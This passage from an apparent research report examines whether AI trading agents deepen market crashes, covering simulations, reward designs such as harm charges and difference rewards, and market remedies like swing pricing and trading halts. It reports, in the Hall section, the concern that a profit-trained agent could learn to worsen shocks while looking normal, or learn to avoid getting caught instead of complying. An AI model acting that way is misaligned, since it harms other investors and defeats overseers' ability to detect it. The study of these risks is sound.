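Here s measures how much the agents' total net trading varies from day to day, relative to market volume. The market's daily volatility is σ, Y measures price impact, and k is the loop gain described earlier. If the agents' trading becomes four times as variable, the index doubles.

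Kohli tested the index on 240 simulated economies with widely different settings, using its value in the first half of each to predict the tail fall in the second half. In economies held back for testing, the index explained 56 per cent of the variation in the tail fall. The agents' share of the market explained 23 per cent, and the concentration of providers explained none. Leaving out k made no difference, because the loop gain was small in most of these economies.

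The index uses total trades, so a supervisor would not need any client's records. Trading platforms could use encryption to combine their totals and add a little random noise to protect individual clients. In Kohli's simulations with at least a million clients, a cap on joint trading worked as well with the noisy total as with the exact one.

The formula and the simulated economies use the same rule for price impact, so the test shows only that the index works when that rule is right. A supervisor would have to re-estimate the relationship from real trading.

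### What would have happened in past crashes

Kohli then replayed real share returns from seven periods of stress and added AI agents that managed 10 per cent of the market. The agents did the most harm in fast crashes. In early 2020, when the 20 shares fell by an average of 39.7 per cent from their peak, the agents deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. When the three remedies were combined, the agents deepened it by about 2.5 points, although the margin of error was slightly larger than that.

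The results were different in slow declines. In the 2008 financial crisis, the agents lowered prices by up to 6 per cent at one stage, but the market's lowest point was 1.5 percentage points higher with them than without them. They had sold early and started buying again before the market bottomed out. In 2022, they made no clear difference to the lowest point.

The replay for 2020 may overstate how much AI agents would add to the fall in prices. Investors with volatility targets were already active then, so the recorded prices include their selling. If AI agents replaced some of those investors, the extra fall would be smaller. The simulation also leaves out investors who plan their trades around the agents. Such investors could buy early and soften the fall, or sell first and make it worse.

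Kohli's agents follow written rules and do not use a language model. Kohli assumed the agents' share of the market, and the results cover only the stocks of 20 large American companies. Smaller companies' stocks and many bonds are harder to sell, so the same rules could do more damage there. Kohli, an independent researcher and the study's only author, released the code and data, so others can check the work.

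Liquidity may be the most important uncertainty. In one test, Kohli let each trade's price impact rise to as much as twice its normal level in turbulent markets, and the remedies still worked. When it could rise to three times normal, one of three simulated markets collapsed without the remedies. On Hyperliquid, price impact rose by much more than that late one evening in October 2025.

### How far the findings conflict

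The studies seem to conflict largely because they measured different things. Ross and colleagues measured how far the price of a single asset strays from its true value. With only one asset, a shared opinion has to move the whole market. Kohli measured falls across 20 shares, where agents with a shared opinion mostly move money from some shares to others. Hansen and Lee measured whether agents follow the crowd when they have their own information.

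The studies of shared models and shared rules largely agree where they examine the same problem. Ross and colleagues and Kohli both found that a false belief shared by all the agents can push prices the wrong way. Neither found much benefit from using diverse providers when the models tend to agree. They differ from Nagaraj and Lee mainly on the remedy. Limiting dependence on one model would contain a fault at its provider, but in Kohli's simulation it would not stop agents with the same overlay from selling together.

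Kohli's main measure would also have missed most of August 2007. The quantitative funds lost heavily, but the market index hardly moved because they were selling some shares and buying back others. Kohli's measure of how share prices move relative to one another fits that episode better. Diversifying providers reduced that measure by about 5 per cent when agents had strong opinions and made no clear difference when their opinions were weaker. More personal advice reduced it by 10 to 15 per cent.

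The distinction between a shared model and a shared rule may fade as clients let AI agents choose their safety rules. Suppose a million clients ask one popular model for a sensible stop-loss level, and it usually suggests 10 per cent. Most of them would then have the same rule because they use the same model. In Kohli's simulation the overlay settings do not depend on the provider, so it cannot show whether more providers would help in that case. Researchers could test this by asking several language models to set limits for many different clients and comparing the answers.

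## Which training objectives would keep an agent from amplifying shocks?

Most training rewards for trading agents cover only the agent's own profit and risk. Adding caution to such a reward usually makes the agent quicker to sell. A reward that also penalizes the agent for the harm its sales do to others can remove its reason to rush to sell, but the support for this comes from mathematical models and from experiments outside finance.

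### Rewards that build in caution

Developers can penalise risk in several ways. One is to penalise the worst few per cent of outcomes:

objective = average profit − w × average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases

The second average is called conditional value at risk, and w sets its weight. Value at risk marks only where the worst cases begin, while conditional value at risk also reflects how bad they are.

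In one version of the mutual fund described earlier, investments return 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. If nobody else leaves, staying gains 1 with probability θ and loses 1 the rest of the time. Unless default is very rare, the worst 5 per cent of cases are all losses of 1, so the agent stays only if 2θ − 1 is greater than w. This means θ must be above 0.5 when w is 0, above 0.6 when w is 0.2, and above 0.75 when w is 0.5.

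A drawdown penalty looks at the path as well as the result:

objective = total profit − w × largest fall from a previous peak

When an agent is 10 per cent below its peak, the only sure way for it to stop this penalty from growing is to cut its holdings, which means selling after the price has fallen. A loss-averse reward instead gives losses more weight than gains, for example twice as much. In the fund game, that double weight alone raised the cutoff for a run from 0.572 to about 0.73.

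All three formulas count only the agent's own results. Suppose an agent holds 10 of the 100 units in a market, and selling one unit lowers the price by 0.5. The price has dropped from 100 to 95, and further bad news is about to lower it by another 5. An agent that trains on recorded prices learns that it can sell all 10 units at 95 instead of holding them while the price falls to 90, which saves 50. In a live market, its own sale would push the price from 95 to 90, so it would receive 92.5 per unit on average and save only 25. The bad news would then lower the price to 85, and the other 90 units would be worth 450 less in total than if the agent had not sold.

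A developer can correct the first error by adding price impact to the simulator, so that the agent learns it will save 25 instead of 50. But the reward still omits the loss of 450 that the agent causes others. None of the three penalties counts that loss, and each gives the agent a stronger incentive to avoid its own.

### Three traders with different rewards

*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, October 2026) compared trading agents that differed in their rewards. The agents traded three cryptocurrencies using hourly prices from March 2024 to February 2026, and could be fully invested, half invested or out of the market. The basic reward was the agent's return after trading costs, divided by recent volatility, minus a penalty for holding anything while the market was crashing. A fully invested agent received the whole penalty and an agent that had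 already sold received none, so the reward directly favored being out of the market during a crash.

The team then adjusted this reward to create three types of agent. A "rational" agent received extra penalties for volatility and frequent trading. A "manipulator" received a bonus for trading often, and a "herd-follower" received one for holding after the price had risen and for staying out after it had fallen.

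The rational agent's decisions depended most on how far the price was below its seven-day high. Aldridge and colleagues interpret this as cutting exposure in a drawdown, which the agent was not programmed to do. On two of the three currencies, one of the two training methods taught the rational agent to hold nothing. Aldridge and colleagues consider this a failure caused by a strong volatility penalty, which an agent can avoid by never investing. Such an agent cannot add to the selling in a crash, but it also leaves the market with one fewer patient buyer after a fall.

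The herd-followers had the most frequent periods of heavy losses, though these were short. The manipulators had the fewest, but theirs lasted longest. These results describe the agents' own returns, and the experiment cannot show which reward would make a crash worse, because each agent trained alone on recorded prices that its trades could not move. The data include the hour on 10 October 2025 when all three currencies had their largest hourly losses, of between 15 and 32 per cent. An agent could learn from that hour that leaving the market early avoids losses, but not what would have happened if many agents had done so. The study was also a small pilot, with one training run for each configuration.

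### Correcting an agent that has learned too much caution

The Q-learning investors in the fund game became too cautious even without a risk penalty, because an agent that leaves after a few defaults no longer gets the good results that would raise its estimate of the value of staying. Developers could correct this in several ways, but researchers have tested only some of them in that game.

Slower updating, one of the tested remedies, delayed the run but did not remove its cause. Making defaults less costly worked better, but it changes the fund rather than the agent.

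Anand and colleagues did not test continued exploration, but their numbers allow a rough estimate of its effect. Suppose each agent keeps choosing at random one time in ten, so that an agent that prefers to redeem still stays by chance once in twenty decisions. At a θ of 0.8, it would usually return within a few dozen decisions if the others have stayed. If they have all left, it needs two good results in a row to return, and a single default would drive it out again. Exploration is therefore probably better at preventing a run than at ending one.

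They objected to permanent exploration because of its cost. In this example, the random choices would make one or two of the 30 active investors redeem by accident each time, costing the investors about 1.5 of the 80 they would otherwise receive together. A full run costs them 30. The objection is stronger for a single client, who would not want an agent to sell at random. Developers could confine the exploration to a simulator, but the agent would then learn about defaults only as accurately as the simulator represents them.

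A third remedy is for the agent to learn from the results of actions it didn't take, such as what the fund pays investors who stayed. This would correct for most streaks of bad luck, but it is less accurate when the agent's own exit affects the result. For example, after a full run on the fund at θ = 0.8, the passive investors receive 1 on average, the same as those who redeemed, so the agent would see no advantage in staying. If it had stayed, the average would have been 1.05, because the fund would have sold fewer assets.

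Haupt and Narayanan showed that two corrections restore risk neutrality in a single learner. The first gives more weight to results from actions the agent rarely chooses, and the second makes the agent optimistic about actions it has seldom tried. Their setting had no other agents whose choices changed the payoffs.

Even perfectly correcting an agent's estimates would not stop panic. An agent with accurate estimates still leaves a fund with a θ of 0.55 if it expects the others to leave, because staying would then pay only 0.72. To change that decision, the training objective has to include someone else's loss.

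### Charging an agent for the harm it does

The simplest way to keep an agent from amplifying shocks is to penalize it in training for the price fall its sale causes. The penalty should depend on the state of the market, because a fixed one would be too high on most days and far too low in a crisis. If selling one unit directly lowers the price by 0.5, the forced sales that follow raise the total fall to 0.5 ÷ (1 − k), where k is the loop gain. The total is 0.5 when nobody else has to sell, about 0.9 when k is 0.45, and 5 when k is 0.9.

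The charge should also be smaller than the total fall in market value. In the earlier example, the other 90 units lost 450 in value, but owners who don't need to sell have only a paper loss, and whoever bought the agent's units paid less for them. Economists have worked out when such price changes do real damage.

Lorenzoni (2008) showed in *Inefficient Credit Booms* that competition can lead firms to borrow too much before a shock and make prices too volatile after it, because each firm ignores how its own future sales will affect the price other firms receive. Firms in the model borrow less than they would if every promise could be enforced. But because some promises can't be enforced, the economy would sometimes do better if firms borrowed even less.

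*Pecuniary Externalities in Economies with Financial Frictions* (Dávila and Korinek, 2016) distinguishes two ways a price change can do harm. First, it can move money between buyers and sellers. One side gains what the other loses, but this still matters if the losers need the money more and could not insure themselves. Second, a fall in price can reduce the value of collateral, so firms can borrow less. This second harm is the product of three quantities: how much an extra unit of borrowing is worth to a constrained firm, how much the borrowing limit depends on the asset's price, and how much that price depends on the firms' wealth.

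Suppose that one more unit of debt would lower the price in a crash by 0.002, and that firms hold 100 units of the asset and can borrow up to 90 per cent of its value. Their combined borrowing limit would then fall by 0.18 in a crash. If each unit they can no longer borrow forces a sale that costs a firm 0.5, the harm is 0.09. With a one in ten chance of a crash, a tax of about 0.9 per cent on borrowing would make firms take this harm into account. If the firms had enough capital that they never reached the limit, being able to borrow an extra unit in a crash would be worth nothing to them, and this part of the tax would be zero.

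The tax applies to borrowing, before any crash. A fund that has already breached its leverage limit has to sell, and a charge on the sale would only add to its loss. But a learning agent that is charged for forced sales in simulated crashes could learn to avoid the charge by borrowing less beforehand. For this to work, its reward must give enough weight to the future, and crashes must occur often enough in training for the agent to connect the charge with its earlier borrowing.

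Dávila and Korinek proved that a fire sale is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of inefficiency. Falling collateral values generally lead to too much borrowing, but transfers between buyers and sellers can lead to too much or too little. A blanket penalty on selling could therefore teach an agent to hold assets that someone else should own. They also found that regulators can often combine several taxes into one, so an agent that already pays such a tax out of its profit should not have the same amount deducted again from its reward.

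### Difference rewards

A trainer with a good simulator can skip the economic formula and measure the harm directly. A difference reward pays the agent the change that its own action makes to the total result of the group:

difference reward = total with the agent's action − total with a fixed default action in its place

Because the second term does not depend on what the agent does, any action that raises the agent's reward raises the group's total by the same amount.

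A difference reward discourages only self-protection that does more harm than good. In the earlier example, each of a hundred agents could avoid a loss of 5 by disturbing the system. When each action added 0.1 to every agent's losses, acting left an agent 4.9 better off but added 10 to the group's losses. The agent's difference reward for acting would be 5 − 10 = −5, so it would not act. When each action added only 0.02, the difference reward would be 5 − 2 = 3, and the agent would still protect itself.

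Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) called this reward "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees the world as it would be without him. In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, they tested it on 168 learning agents that each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night was best with six visitors and nearly worthless when crowded. They compared it with two other rewards by measuring the group's total for the week under each.

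When each agent received an equal share of its own night's value, the agents spread out evenly, every night was overcrowded and the group's total was 3.25. When every agent received the group's total as its reward, that total was 6.01 after 2,000 weeks. It would eventually have reached the best possible level, but with so many agents, the effect of each one's choice was hard to detect. The difference reward produced a total of 13.05, close to the maximum, and reached this level more than 30 times as fast as the shared reward.

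The group achieved this by sending six agents to each of six nights and the other 132 to the seventh, which was then worth almost nothing. If the agents had been people, most would have had a bad evening for the benefit of the other 36. A difference reward maximises the total regardless of how it is divided among the agents.

In a later experiment on sending data through a network, Wolpert and Tumer (*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, 2011) found that costs were up to 32 per cent higher when each router chose the lowest-cost path for its own traffic than when routers learned from rewards aligned with the network's total cost. They also describe a road network in which six drivers each face a cost of 83. After a new link opens, each driver chooses the best route individually, and the cost rises to 92 for all of them. A quicker way out of a fund could harm its investors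 similarly, because each would gain from being able to use it but all could lose if everyone did. Wolpert and Tumer note that a toll on a congested link is a special case of their method, because it changes what each agent pursues.

### The redemption game with a difference reward

The fund game shows what this would mean for a financial agent. The results below are calculated from the model of Anand and colleagues, who did not train agents on this reward.

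At a θ of 0.6, each unit of assets that the fund keeps will return 1.2 on average. An investor who redeems receives 1, but the fund must sell assets worth 1.25 to pay for it. One more redemption therefore changes the total for all 50 investors by

1 − 1.25 × 1.2 = −0.5

With a difference reward, redeeming always scores −0.5 and staying scores zero, whether nobody else redeems or everyone does. The agent therefore doesn't need to guess what the others will do, as it would with an ordinary reward. If all 30 active investors learned from this reward, there would be no run and each would receive 1.2 instead of 1.

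Redeeming helps the group only if 1 is more than 1.25 × 2θ, which means θ must be below 0.4, so the cutoff for a run falls from 0.572 to 0.4. Anand and colleagues place the boundary for efficient redemptions at 0.5, the point below which an investor would leave even if nobody else did. Between 0.4 and 0.5, leaving is still better for the investor, but the others lose more than the investor gains.

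The result depends on which investors' money the objective includes. Suppose the provider of the 30 active agents trained them to maximise the total for its own clients and left out the 20 passive investors. If 29 agents had already left, the last agent's exit would raise the clients' total by 0.21, because the passive investors would bear much of the cost. A full run would therefore still be possible.

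When there is default risk, what agents learn from experience depends on the baseline action, which is the one the difference reward compares against. If the baseline is to stay, staying always scores zero, while redeeming scores 1 after a default and −1.5 otherwise. Redeeming is then the uncertain choice, so the hot stove effect pushes agents towards staying. At a θ of 0.3, redeeming is right, with an average score of 0.25, but two outcomes in a row without a default would teach a Q-learning agent to stop redeeming. If the baseline is to redeem, the earlier bias towards redeeming returns, although at a θ of 0.8 it would take seven defaults in a row to trigger it instead of five. A trainer can avoid both biases by updating the estimates for both actions each time, using the totals already calculated for the difference reward.

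### What the client stands to lose

The main objection is that other agents may not have the same training. If one agent with a difference reward stays in the fund at θ = 0.6 while the 29 others run, its client receives 0.79 instead of 1. An adviser with a duty to put clients first could hardly defend this loss by pointing out that other investors had lost less.

The loss becomes less likely as more agents stay. If 10 of the 30 active investors in this fund are sure to stay, a selfish investor can expect at most 19 others to leave. Staying then pays slightly more than 1 even in the worst case, so selfish investors have no reason to run. Everyone receives 1.2, and no client makes a sacrifice. The table shows how many such agents a fund would need, assuming everyone knows θ and knows that these agents will stay.

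| Strength of investments (θ) | Agents that must stay to rule out a run |
|---|---|
| 0.52 | 23 |
| 0.55 | 16 |
| 0.60 | 10 |
| 0.65 | 6 |
| 0.70 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 1 |

The first clients to adopt such agents would take the most risk, and they would do so in the weakest funds, where preventing a run requires the most agents. A large provider could avoid this problem in a fund with a θ of 0.6 by converting enough agents at once, but a small provider could not.

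When θ is between 0.4 and 0.5, wide adoption of the difference reward does not help the client. At a θ of 0.45, each client would receive 0.9 if every agent stayed, but could get 1 by leaving. The passive investors would gain more than the clients lost. A developer could avoid this loss to clients by using the difference reward only when θ is above 0.5, where staying benefits every client if enough others also stay. This would give up some of the total gain, but the objective would be easier to reconcile with a duty to clients.

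Selfish agents may also exploit considerate ones. They cannot do so in the fund at 0.6 once enough agents stay, because staying is then best for them too. They have more opportunities in a trading market, where an agent penalized for price impact will sell in small pieces over a long period. Other traders can predict these sales and exploit them through the predatory trading described earlier.

The other practical difficulty is that an agent cannot see the group's total. Sometimes it doesn't need to, as in the bar experiment, where each agent could work out its reward from the attendance on its own night, or in the fund, where the score for redeeming depends only on the selling cost and the expected return. But the harm from a sale in a stressed market depends on how many other investors are close to a limit, and nobody publishes that information outside a few public blockchains.

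Trainers can partly solve this problem by using full information in the simulator and then releasing an agent that acts only on what it can observe. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes this approach as standard for training groups of agents. However, the quality of the training depends on the simulator's assumptions about other investors.

For LLM agents, the amount of computation is a further obstacle. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) explains that to calculate a difference reward, the trainer must run the situation again with the default action or use a model to predict the outcome. Repeating long written reasoning for every agent takes a lot of computation, so *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* proposes estimates that need less because they reuse answers the agents have already produced.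 Its agents work together on one task for one owner, whereas competing firms would first have to agree on what total to maximise and who would calculate it.

A single firm can apply the principle to its own agents today. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) describes a simulated trading desk with one agent that quotes prices and another that manages risk. When the quoting agent earned the spread and the risk manager paid for the inventory, the quoting agent had no reason to avoid trades that would later lose money. Adding the price move after each trade to the quoting agent's reward corrected this, and the desk then learned a strategy that also worked on data it had not seen. The new reward made the quoting agent count a cost it had been passing to the risk manager, but it left out any cost to traders outside the firm.

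### Training many agents together under stress

Training many agents in the same simulated market lets each one learn how others respond to its sales, and developers can add price shocks, rising margin requirements and disappearing buyers. *PowerMarketJax* (2026) provides this kind of simulator for electricity markets. In its experiments, what agents learned depended strongly on the market's design and on the profit signal each agent received. *PowerMarketJax* suggests using such simulations to stress-test new market designs.

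However, training agents together does not make them take account of the harm they do to others. The Q-learning investors in the fund game trained together and learned to run. An agent rewarded only for its own profit may respond to many simulated crashes by getting better at leaving first. Simulated crashes help reveal this behaviour and let a charge or difference reward discourage it during training, but what the agent learns from them still depends on its objective.

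Risk aversion can make groups of learning agents more predictable. In most games, computing an equilibrium for perfectly rational agents is impractical. In *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024) studied agents that are wary of one another's unpredictable behaviour and sometimes make mistakes. They proved that with enough risk aversion and enough error, learning algorithms can find an equilibrium for such agents in any game with a finite number of actions and rounds. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) extended this to a form of Q-learning for two players in games without a fixed end.

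An equilibrium that is easy to find can still be a bad one. In a stag hunt, two players each choose between a hare, which pays 2 whatever the other does, and a stag, which pays 4 if both choose it and nothing to a player who tries alone. Hunting the hare resembles redeeming from a fund, and hunting the stag resembles staying. One common risk-averse objective values an uncertain payoff u at

−(1 ÷ τ) × log(average of e^(−τu))

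A larger τ gives more weight to bad outcomes. A risk-neutral player hunts the stag if the other player is at least 50 per cent likely to do so, but a player with τ at 1 needs that likelihood to be at least 88 per cent.

In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a grid version of this game. Less risk-averse pairs learned to hunt the stag and earned a combined reward of about 60, while the most risk-averse pairs hunted hares instead and earned about 20.

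When the researchers made one partner behave erratically, the cautious pairs' earnings hardly changed, while the stag hunters' earnings fell sharply. In a second game, where two agents cook and deliver soup, Gonzales and colleagues found that moderate risk aversion reduced performance only slightly in normal play. When a partner took a fixed, unhelpful action 30 per cent of the time, moderately cautious agents kept 60 to 80 per cent of their usual performance, while the least cautious kept less than 40 per cent.

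This supports some caution in agents that depend on unreliable partners. But the measure of success was how well the agents coped with another agent's failure, and a hare hunter does well by that measure even when its choice leaves its partner with nothing. For a fund or a market, developers would also need to measure how much the cautious agent's choice harms the others.

### Hall's rule book

In the May 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall of the Bank of England warned about training agents purely for profit and suggested a possible remedy. Hall imagined two future trading agents, "Val" and "Flo". Val estimates what assets are worth and trades when prices differ from its estimates. Flo predicts what other traders will be forced to do. Val might fail when conditions change suddenly, but Flo could learn that unstable markets offer the largest profits, which would give it an incentive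 to make a shock worse. Its behaviour on a normal day might not reveal this incentive.

Hall suggested training such agents on the financial rule book. The idea came from a 2022 paper in which the AI company Anthropic trained a language model to judge and revise its own answers according to a written list of principles called a constitution. Hall thought each firm would have to adapt the rules to its own model, update the training whenever the agent's behaviour departed from what regulators intended, and keep repeating it so the agent did not forget. Firms would also need to test whether the agent had learned to value compliance or only to avoid getting caught.

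The warning about Flo now has some experimental support from simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in which planning algorithms learned to exploit trend-followers. There is less evidence on written rules as a remedy. Aldridge and colleagues changed numerical rewards instead, but their manipulator shows how easily a bonus for frequent trading can create the kind of agent such rules are meant to stop.

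Language models make Hall's idea easier to try because they can read rules directly, but developers can just as easily give them the opposite instructions. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) prompts each simulated trader to maximise its own utility, "not the group's welfare, not market health, not fairness". A Q-learning agent cannot read, so its developers would have to turn each rule into a penalty, and any harm they left out would not reduce the agent's reward.

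Training an agent to follow rules also prevents only what the rules forbid. Laws against market manipulation could restrain Flo, because it would be trying to move prices, but they don't forbid a fund from selling after a loss or a depositor from withdrawing money. Hall also wanted trading agents to have tightly monitored stop-loss limits, which protect the firm but can cause many agents to sell at the same price. An agent could follow every rule it had learned and still join a fire sale, unless the rules changed what happens when everyone sells at once.

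## Which market rules and agreements stop a race for the exit?

A rule that covers everyone in a bank, fund or market can stop a run without changing any agent's goals. An exit charge or a guarantee, for example, changes the payoffs for all agents at once, while retraining helps only if enough of them receive it.

### Guarantees and emergency loans

Deposit insurance removes a depositor's reason to care what other depositors do. In the earlier example of a bank with 100 depositors, those who waited got nothing if everyone else withdrew. If an insurer guarantees each of them 1.1, waiting pays at least as much as withdrawing, so depositors who don't need cash wait. The bank then keeps its investments to maturity, and the insurer pays only if those investments turn out bad.

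Deposit insurance prevents runs only if it covers the deposits and depositors trust it. Most deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were above the insured limit, and US authorities protected all the bank's deposits two days after it closed. Software depositors may not respond to insurance as theory predicts. In Rajan and Ruaño's simulation, many withdrew even though they were insured. However, an agent that manages a customer's cash could split $1 million among four banks so that all of it is insured. That would make runs rarer but expose the insurer to larger losses.

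The main objection to deposit insurance is that it encourages banks to take risks. Suppose a bank's owners put in 10 and its depositors 90. The bank can make safe loans that return 105, or risky ones that return 130 or 70 with equal chance, an average of only 100. Uninsured depositors who understood the risky plan would demand a promise of 110 to break even, which would leave the owners with an average of 10. The safe loans would leave them with 15, so the owners choose the safe loans. Insured depositors accept 90 under either plan, so the risky loans leave the owners with an average of 20, while the insurer loses an average of 10.

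Studies of real banks have found both benefits and harms from deposit insurance. Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache studied 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, especially where institutions were weak. A later study by Deniz Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Min Zhu found that banks in countries with generous insurance took more risk before the 2008 crisis but were safer during it. Supervisors try to keep the added safety without the extra risk-taking by requiring banks to hold more capital and by charging riskier banks higher premiums.

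A central bank can also lend to a bank that is short of cash, so that the borrower does not have to sell assets at a loss. In the fund game, this would narrow the range in which panic is possible. The usual guide is still Walter Bagehot's 1873 rule that a central bank should lend freely in a panic, against good collateral and at a high interest rate. Banks hesitate to ask for these loans because a request can make them look weak.

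Danielsson argues that a bank's AI might act before the bank's chief executive can answer a call from the central bank, and proposes lending facilities that open automatically. Banks would not have to ask for loans, so borrowing would carry less stigma. But officials would have little time to judge whether a borrower was solvent, and trading agents could learn what triggers the lending and take more risk because of it.

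### Making leavers pay for the sales they cause

Swing pricing lowers the price at which investors leave a fund on days of heavy withdrawals, so that they bear the cost of the sales. The mutual fund described earlier had to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay a leaver 1. Under full swing pricing the leaver receives 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8, and the fund sells assets worth exactly 1, which is the leaver's own share. Those who stay receive 2θ whether nobody leaves or everybody does. Leaving is better only if 0.8 is more than 2θ, so the cutoff is

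θ = 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.4

A difference reward produced the same cutoff, but with an exit charge the agents can remain entirely selfish. The table shows what happens when the fund charges too little. Its figures follow from the payoff formula of Anand and colleagues, who did not test an exit charge.

| Leaver receives | Assets sold to pay one leaver | θ below which an investor leaves even if nobody else does | θ below which a run occurs (precise private signals) |
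|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.572 |
| 0.90 | 1.125 | 0.45 | 0.480 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.400 |

Half the full reduction removes more than half of the panic range, so even a rough estimate helps a fund a lot. But the fund has to update its estimate as the market changes. If the liquidation cost doubled to 0.5 and the fund still paid 0.8, it would have to sell 1.2 for each leaver, and panic would again be possible up to θ of about 0.445.

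The charge should help with learned caution too. A Q-learning agent would need a longer run of defaults before it preferred to exit at the lower price. After that, a single good result would bring it back even if all the other agents had left, because their exits would no longer reduce the payoff from staying. Researchers could check this by rerunning the experiment with one payoff changed.

In *Swing Pricing and Fragility in Open-End Mutual Funds*, Jin, Kacperczyk and colleagues (2022) used investor-level transaction records from British corporate bond funds and found that swing pricing eliminated the advantage of leaving first and significantly reduced withdrawals during market stress. In an earlier draft (2020), they found the effect particularly among institutional investors, who probably watch exit prices more closely than households do. An AI agent would presumably respond as the institutions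 did if its data or prompt included the swing pricing rule.

Under swing pricing, people who leave because they need the money receive only 0.8 for a share with a book value of 1, so they lose the kind of insurance that the bank in the earlier example gave its depositors. Fund managers also worry that customers will dislike an exit price they can't know in advance. American mutual funds have been allowed to use swing pricing since 2018, but hardly any have.

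### The British pension funds of 2022

An exit charge would have done little in the gilt crisis of September 2022, because the sellers were selling to meet collateral calls on positions they had taken to reduce risk, rather than to get out before others.

Many British employers had promised pensions payable over several decades, and the present value of such promises rises when interest rates fall. Pension schemes protected themselves with liability-driven investment (LDI), which means holding assets whose value moves with that of the promises. Most schemes did not have enough money to match the promises with gilts (British government bonds) and also hold shares for growth, so they borrowed.

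A scheme might owe pensions worth 100 and have assets of 90. It keeps 60 in shares and other investments and puts 30 into an LDI fund, which borrows 60 and buys 90 of long-term gilts. If yields rise enough to lower the value of both gilts and pensions by 20 per cent, the scheme owes 80. The fund's gilts are worth 72, leaving equity of 12 after its debt. Together with the 60 in other investments, the scheme has 72 in all. It can still cover 90 per cent of its promises, so the hedge has worked as intended.

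But the LDI fund's leverage is now 6 instead of 3. To return to 3, it must either get another 12 from the scheme or sell 36 of its 72 in gilts. The scheme can easily afford the 12, but its trustees may take a week or more to approve a transfer and sell other investments. The fund only has a day or two, so it sells the gilts.

On 23 September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. The yield on 30-year gilts rose from about 3.8 per cent the day before to about 5 per cent on 27 September. Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds received calls for more collateral and sold gilts to raise it, which pushed yields higher and led to more calls. The problem was worst in pooled funds, which could not quickly collect money from the many small pension schemes that shared them. These funds made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the LDI market. LDI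 managers warned the Bank of England that they might have to sell £50 billion of long-term gilts within days, in a market that usually traded about £12 billion a day.

On 28 September, the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-term gilts a day until 14 October. The 30-year yield fell by more than a percentage point on the day of the announcement. The Bank later raised the daily limit and added inflation-linked gilts, but bought only £19.3 billion in total, less than a third of the £65 billion it had first offered to buy. The promise of a buyer seems to have calmed the market more than the purchases did. Analysts at the Bank later estimated that forced selling had caused at least half of the fall in gilt prices, which implies a loop gain of at least 0.5.

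The purchases carried the same danger as deposit insurance, since they rescued funds that had borrowed too much. They were also hard to reconcile with the Bank's attempt to reduce inflation by raising interest rates and selling gilts. The Bank therefore kept to its deadline. Three days beforehand, Governor Andrew Bailey publicly told the funds to finish raising money. Yields rose again, but the funds used the time to build larger reserves, and the Bank had resold all the gilts by mid-January.

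Schemes whose funds had already sold gilts were worse off than if they had kept them. In the example, if prices return to their old level after the fund has sold 36 of gilts, the scheme again owes 100 but has only 81 instead of 90. When rates fell, these schemes no longer had the hedge meant to protect them against that fall.

Regulators have since asked LDI funds to keep enough spare collateral to survive a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. In 2025 the Bank also opened a facility that can lend to pension schemes, insurers and LDI funds against their gilts during severe stress. A loan would have solved the problem in this example without a gilt sale, even to the central bank.

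### Trading halts

Even when a central bank neither buys nor lends, an exchange can stop trading. A market-wide halt gives buyers time to find money and check whether bad news is true, and it interrupts the loop in which falling prices force sales that push prices down further. In American share markets, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 index stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 per cent stops it again, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The 7 per cent limit stopped trading four times in March 2020.

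A halt also prevents investors from selling, so those who see it coming may sell earlier. If being unable to sell during a halt would cost an investor three times as much as selling now at a poor price, the investor sells once the chance of a halt is above one in three. That sale lowers the price and makes a halt more likely, which gives others more reason to sell. The prospect of a halt can therefore cause a run, which is often called the magnet effect.

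China's experience in January 2016 made this fear famous. New rules stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index fell by 5 per cent and closed the market for the day if it fell by 7 per cent. On 4 January, the day the rules took effect, the index reached the first limit shortly after one o'clock and the second within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January, the index hit both limits and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rules that evening.

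The two limits were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had little time to sell before the second. But investors were also frightened by other things that week, including a weaker currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. We can't tell from two days of trading how much of the fall the rules caused.

Theory mostly supports the magnet effect, in which the prospect of a trading halt pushes prices toward the limit that triggers it. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in 1994 that traders may sell earlier when a halt looks likely. In a more recent model, Hui Chen and colleagues found that a halt rule lowers prices, raises volatility near the limit and makes the market more likely to reach it. Evidence from share markets is weaker. David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no magnet effect on the Spanish exchange, where reaching a limit triggers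 a short auction. An industry group that examined the four American halts of March 2020 did not find a significant effect either.

Money market funds provide clearer evidence of a rush. Under American rules adopted in 2014, these funds could charge exit fees or suspend withdrawals once their liquid assets fell below 30 per cent of the total. Lei Li and colleagues found that in March 2020 investors withdrew faster from funds that were closer to that threshold. Regulators later removed the link between the threshold and these restrictions. The share market may differ because investors there expect to be stuck for less time. A fund could suspend withdrawals for up to ten business days, while the first American share halt lasts 15 minutes. Short halts with limits far apart therefore look safer than China's design. Software agents track exactly how far away a limit is, so a badly placed one could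 make them sell faster than people would.

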